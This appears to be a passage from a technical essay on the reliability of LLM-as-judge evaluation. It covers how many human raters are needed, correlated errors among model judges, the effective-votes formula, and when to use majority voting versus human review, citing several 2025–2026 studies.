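People disagree less about short factual answers than about legal essays. The two annotators who looked up facts for Feng and colleagues disagreed on 11% of answers. An evaluator should therefore measure human disagreement on the same kind of answers the judges are grading.

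Two or three experts are also too few to show whether an answer divides experts. If 80% of experts would accept an answer, a panel of three would agree unanimously 52% of the time, and the answer would look uncontroversial. A panel of ten would agree unanimously only 11% of the time.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines how to divide a fixed budget between more test items and more raters per item. The researchers simulated ratings based on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. Reliable comparisons that captured the range of opinion generally needed more than ten raters per item, compared with the usual one to five. If only the majority label mattered, many items with a few raters each worked better. About 1,000 ratings were often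 enough if they were divided between items and raters in a way that suited the purpose.

These numbers don't transfer directly to factual accuracy, because the datasets concern matters of opinion. The numbers may also be too low. When the simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 for another dataset. Raters, like judges, can be consistently strict or lenient, and a small group may happen to contain mostly strict ones.

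A large panel of language models is a poor substitute for the experts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) had 32 models label three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. About 100 people had labelled each question. The models' votes matched the split in the human labels about as well as the votes of 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would have. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar models would match it only as well as about four people at most.

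### When the reference is wrong

If experts agree with one another and reject the reference, the reference is probably wrong. Having experts check every reference would be expensive, so they could check only those that several judges contradict. The judges would have to answer the questions without seeing the references, since a judge that follows its reference can't expose a mistake in it.

The evidence that automatic warning signs can identify faulty items is weak. *BenchBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write benchmark questions, had two people check 146 of those questions for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the items, but alpha was only 0.32. These figures imply that both people flagged the same one item and that only one person flagged each of four others. Across the six models that wrote the questions, the rate of fatal flaws correlated at 0.46 with the rate of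 items marked as broken by automatic checks. With only six models, the 95% interval ran from −0.57 to 1.00, which is too wide to tell whether the checks are useful.

Judges can also all disagree with a correct reference. In the physics study, all five AI markers gave full marks to the wrong answer about the jug. Unanimous disagreement with a reference is a good reason to check it again, but not to change it without checking.

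### Why judges make the same mistakes

Five judges that accept the same answer would provide five separate pieces of evidence if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong on one answer in 100,000. If they always made the same mistakes, all five would be wrong on one in ten.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models share many mistakes. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

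That comparison probably exaggerates how peculiar the shared errors are to language models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people choose them too. An error in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake. But tempting options and errors in the key don't obviously explain why more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

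Shared mistakes can distort a score in either direction. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and a weaker system answers 60 of those 80 correctly and gets the other 40 questions wrong. Both are wrong on the 20 questions the judge doesn't know. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those, and the judge grades against its own answers, the system scores 72 instead of 60.

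Now suppose a stronger system correctly answers the same 80 questions as the judge and ten more. Both get the other ten wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to six of them. The judge marks the system's ten extra correct answers wrong and the six shared wrong answers correct, so the system scores 86 instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models' answers as the answer key. The judges inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially ones from their own company or family, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

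### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of judges with shared errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when all the judges make the same errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but a correlation of ρ makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much.

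Five judges with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Running one judge several times adds little information beyond its first vote. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested repeated votes from the same model on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons between two responses. The correlation between the votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. By the formula, five votes from a Qwen3 model were worth about 1.0 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model were worth 1.3 to 1.4.

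The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the votes were independent, its accuracy should have fallen as votes were added, because a single vote was wrong more than half of the time. Five independent votes would have been right only about 43% of the time.

The stronger evidence is that Yang and colleagues predicted the juries' accuracy well with a model in which votes share errors. The model gives each item its own probability that the judge gets it right, so all votes on a hard item are likely to be wrong. Its predictions were typically off by 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independent votes. Repeated runs can remove the noise that Haldar and Hockenmaier measured, but not the mistakes a judge makes every time.

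Panels of different models do only slightly better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges on language-inference questions like those Li and colleagues used. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested them on choices between two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used them to check data about products sold online.

| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
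|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 0.43 to 0.49 (implied) | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated with one another as three Gemini models were.

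Differences in ability mattered more. Errors by the leading models and the small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, so a mixed panel of 11 had 3.8 effective votes. Its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Ten small judges had nearly as many effective votes as the mixed panel, but their majority was right only 60.3% of the time, partly because ties counted as wrong. A panel can have more effective votes and still be less accurate, because effective votes measure only how independent the judges' errors are.

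Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two models in a panel of the most accurate ones with less accurate models can improve the panel. The replacements ranked 15th to 32nd out of 32 in accuracy, but they helped because the strong models they replaced had mostly duplicated other members. The gains were small, at 0.1 to 1.1 points of accuracy, and finding such replacements requires items with trusted labels.

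Some of the correlation between judges' errors may come from the questions. If an item is hard for everyone, even judges that work independently will tend to fail on it together. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so human disagreement explains little of it. (An item can be easy for people and hard for every language model, however, and this test wouldn't detect that.)

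Ambiguous labels could also matter, since Kohli counted the most common human label as correct even when it barely led. But the nine judges still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Ignoring the errors that judges share can make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 items, they produce 1,000 votes, but on only 100 items. Hossain and colleagues ran one significance test that counted every vote separately and another that counted each item once. In 22% of repeated samples of factuality questions, only the first test found a significant difference. This happened in 28% of samples for another category, but in at most 2% for maths. Counting each item once avoids the problem without requiring an estimate of how correlated the judges' errors are.

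### Agreement on a different standard

Judges can also agree because they share a standard that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with human raters on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer on three rubrics. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

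| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge and person, as a share of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |

If judges and people were looking for the same thing and were equally noisy, the first three figures in each row would be about the same. For linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agree with one another as much as people do, but they agree much less with people. Someone who looked only at agreement between judges couldn't notice this.

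Mukherjee and colleagues describe task quality as objective, because raters can check whether an answer meets the requirements of the task, and the other two rubrics as subjective. Calling the hallucination rubric subjective is strange, since raters should also be able to check whether an answer contains invented facts. The low correlation between people suggests that they either understood the rubric differently or couldn't easily check the facts. We may therefore learn more about judging accuracy without a reference from the hallucination result than from the reassuring 88%.

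Averaging the scores of several judges helps only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues represent each correlation as an angle between two lists of scores, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. On task quality, the average of two judges was closer to the human scores than a third person was. On the other two rubrics, they estimate that averaging any number of similar judges would not get as close to the human scores as one person does.

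The estimated shortfall is small, though. In terms of correlation, an unlimited panel would reach 0.40 on linguistic acceptability, against 0.43 for a person, and 0.43 on hallucinations, against 0.44. These estimates extrapolate from only five judges, so the differences could easily disappear. The difference between one judge and one person is much better established.

### Majority voting or human review

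When judges disagree, an evaluator can accept the majority verdict or send the answer to a person. Kohli's 1,000 items show which errors each method misses.

| Verdicts of the nine judges | Items | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 290 | 29 |
| Divided | 681 | 430 | 251 |

Majority voting leaves all 280 errors in place. If people labelled every divided item correctly, only the 29 unanimous errors would remain, but people would have to label 68% of the items. They would also make mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

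All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of those they were divided, because the task had three labels and the judges chose different wrong ones. Human review of divided verdicts would catch these 22, but no voting rule could, because no judge chose the right label. With only two labels, "accurate" and "inaccurate", judges that are all wrong are always unanimous, so this kind of review misses more than it would here.

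Having a person review only the answers on which judges disagree may miss many mistakes when the judges are strong and alike. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok were right about 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. At those rates, when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. A person who reviewed only the disagreements between two such judges would see about 40% of the first judge's mistakes, compared with 92% if the errors were independent.

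Human review takes much less work when judges grade answers against a reference. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, a person could have covered most of the judges' known errors by reviewing only the 47 ambiguous answers out of 600. Nobody knows how many errors remain among the other 553, because the judges' own majority verdict determined their labels.

Majority voting is still a sensible default if nobody is available to review the answers. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses 100 human-labelled examples to choose between majority voting and more elaborate methods, including one that gives less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors. The selector chose majority voting on all eight factuality datasets they tried. But on a set of safety comparisons, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was less accurate (68%) than the three judges were on average (71%).

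A second judge also shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge, which adding test items can't show. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), two judges with 30 items gave a more reliable result on three of four benchmarks than one judge could with any number of items.

Neither voting nor human review of divided verdicts can detect an error on which all the judges agree, so humans also have to label some of the answers on which the judges are unanimous. Judges can reduce the number of labels needed, but Kohli, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more capable than the model it grades can at best halve the number of trusted labels, whatever method is used to correct its bias.

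People can estimate how often the judges are wrong together by checking a random sample of unanimous answers. If they had checked 100 of Kohli's 319 unanimous items, they would have found about nine errors and could have estimated the error rate to within about five percentage points. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.
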